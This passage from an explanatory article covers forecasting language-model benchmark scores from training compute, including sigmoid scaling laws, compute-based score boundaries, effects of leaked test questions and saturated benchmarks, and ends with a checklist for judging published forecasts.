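Each family has its own θ and ν. A sigmoid then relates S to the success rate on a new task, with the same constants for every family. Combining the two steps gives a sigmoid in log compute for each family, which in its basic form is

Q = 1 / (1 + A / C^α)

where A and α depend on the family. At high success rates, this is almost the same as the compute law with E = 0, but it falls much more slowly for weak models. With the same A and α, the sigmoid gives 18% where the compute law gives 1%.

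Ruan and colleagues fitted their law to models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and tested it on larger ones. For several supposedly emergent tasks, they made the test harder by using an even lower limit or dropping an overlapping benchmark. The capability factors predicted the larger models' scores much better than compute did. They also predicted GPT-4's performance on tests of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, by fitting only weaker models. They published their formulas in May 2024, checked them against 20 newer models that September, and reported that the predictions for the emergent tasks remained accurate.

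The method can no longer forecast a model's performance before training. Predicting GPT-4's score as an agent required its scores on simpler benchmarks. Forecasting from planned compute would require θ and ν for the model's training recipe, which must be estimated from earlier models in the same family. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not account for leaked test questions or for differences in efficiency within a family.

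### The score attainable for a given budget

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (February 2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues went back to pretraining compute, but used it to estimate how high a score developers can reach after post-training, rather than to predict each model's score. They used about 5,000 existing results, mainly from the Open LLM Leaderboard (a public ranking of open models), and tested 2,400 models themselves.

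For each benchmark, the team fitted a sigmoid in log₁₀ C, with a free floor and ceiling, to estimate the score that 98% of models with a given pretraining compute would not exceed. The fit therefore penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below. The team preferred this to fitting the highest score at each level of compute, which would depend on how many models people had tried and on a few exceptional results.

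| Benchmark | Task | Attainable accuracy at 10^24 FLOP | Change in the boundary over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% | Some early improvement |
| BBH | Hard tasks from BIG-bench | 70.0% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in MATH | 53.9% | Kept rising |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | 53.5% | Stable |
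| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 56.3% | Stable |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundaries held over time by dividing the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next. The share of newer models that scored at or below the boundary differed from the intended 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a constant boundary that ignored compute. This calibration error does not measure how far the boundary was from the right accuracy.

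Calibration error is also a weak test. A useless boundary at 100% accuracy would have an error of only 2%, because every model would score at or below it. The loss that the team minimised in the fit is better evidence because it also measures how far scores are from the boundary. On newer models, this loss was 21% lower for the sigmoid than for the constant boundary. Dividing the models into groups by compute and giving each group its own constant did almost as well, so compute is informative, but the exact shape of the curve matters little. The team tested only compute budgets that both periods covered, so the results don't show whether the fit extrapolates to larger budgets.

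The table's figure for MATH Level 5 comes from a single fit to models from different dates. A budget of 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a 13-billion-parameter model on about 13 trillion tokens. In a separate fit that used model size and release date, the mathematics boundary for models of this size rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, so a forecast for mathematics also needs a date. Newer models may have trained on more tokens, but better post-training probably explains much of the rise. Pretrained models scored far below the boundary on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, but close to it on MMLU-Pro.

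These results also raise doubts about relating several capability factors to compute. When Zhang and colleagues extracted factors from their own data, only the first clearly rose with compute, while the second and third were almost flat.

A boundary is useful for deciding whether a target score is realistic for a given budget, but it does not predict what a particular model will score. It also describes existing models, so a model trained with a new kind of recipe could exceed it.

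### Recent forecasts by developers

In 2025 and 2026, no laboratory seems to have published a forecast of a specific benchmark score that it had registered before training the model. Meta used a scaling law to compare the efficiency of Muse Spark's recipe with that of earlier models, but its announcement gives no predicted benchmark score.

The closest example is from Marin, the team behind the Delphi models. According to the model card for *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin registered a forecast of its largest model's final loss that came within 0.2%, using 1/300 of that model's compute. Marin also forecasts MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K scores in two steps, but the registered result on the card is for loss. OpenAI's 2023 forecast for GPT-4 on HumanEval therefore remains the clearest example of a laboratory predicting benchmark performance before a large run had finished.

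### Leaked questions

Test questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then remember the answers. If it has memorised a share m of the answers and solves the other problems at its true rate Q, its measured success rate is

m + (1 - m) · Q

Leakage distorts low scores most on the logarithmic scale. With m = 5%, a true rate of 1% is measured as 6%, while a true rate of 90% is measured as 90.5%. Suppose ten times the compute raises the true rate from 1% to 10%, which corresponds to α = 0.30. The measured rates are 6% and 14.5%, and the fitted exponent is 0.16. But if larger models memorise more of the answers, the fitted exponent can be too high. When only the target model has seen the questions, leakage can be mistaken for a more efficient training recipe.

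A released model can score far above the trend. On the leaderboard, Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best scores among models built on the same pretrained model were 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they suggest that isolated results like this can come from leakage or from training aimed at one benchmark.

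They also looked for leakage from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025. Using 90 models, they predicted AIME scores from scores on MATH-500, an older set of problems, and checked whether models released after the competition did better than expected. They did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.15). The test can't rule out a small amount of leakage. Even a clear difference would not have proved leakage, because newer models may have had more RL on competition problems, which could raise AIME scores more than MATH-500 scores.

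### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes them well. At that point, small errors in Q are large relative to -ln Q. The table shows how much extra compute would raise the score by one percentage point if α = 0.3 and E = 0.

| Change in success rate | Fall in -ln Q | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
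| 50% to 51% | 3% | 1.1 times |
| 80% to 81% | 6% | 1.2 times |
| 90% to 91% | 10% | 1.4 times |
| 95% to 96% | 20% | 2.1 times |
| 98% to 99% | 50% | 10 times |

At 98%, one percentage point of noise, or a few wrong answer keys, can look like the effect of ten times the compute.

Zhang and colleagues saw a related problem on an older version of the leaderboard. By the third of its four periods, scores had stopped improving on all six benchmarks, and models with more compute still clearly did better only on MMLU. They suspect that the benchmarks were too old or badly affected by leakage. A curve fitted to such scores would suggest that compute hardly matters, even though the models might still differ considerably on harder problems.

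### Checklist for a published forecast

1. Did the forecaster publish or register the prediction before anyone knew the score?
2. Were all the inputs available before training? A forecast that uses the finished model's loss or its scores on other benchmarks does not meet this condition.
3. Did the developer disclose C? If not, how much does the forecast change when C is twice or half the estimate?
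4. Do the fitted models share the target's data and recipe?
5. Does the forecast specify the post-training, the amount of reasoning and the number of attempts?
6. How far is the target beyond the largest fitted model, and has the method worked over that distance before?
7. Does the forecast do better than a simple guess, such as the score of the best existing model?
8. Does the stated range cover the model's measured score, or only uncertainty in the curve?
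9. Has anyone checked the benchmark for leaked questions, and is there still room for scores to rise?
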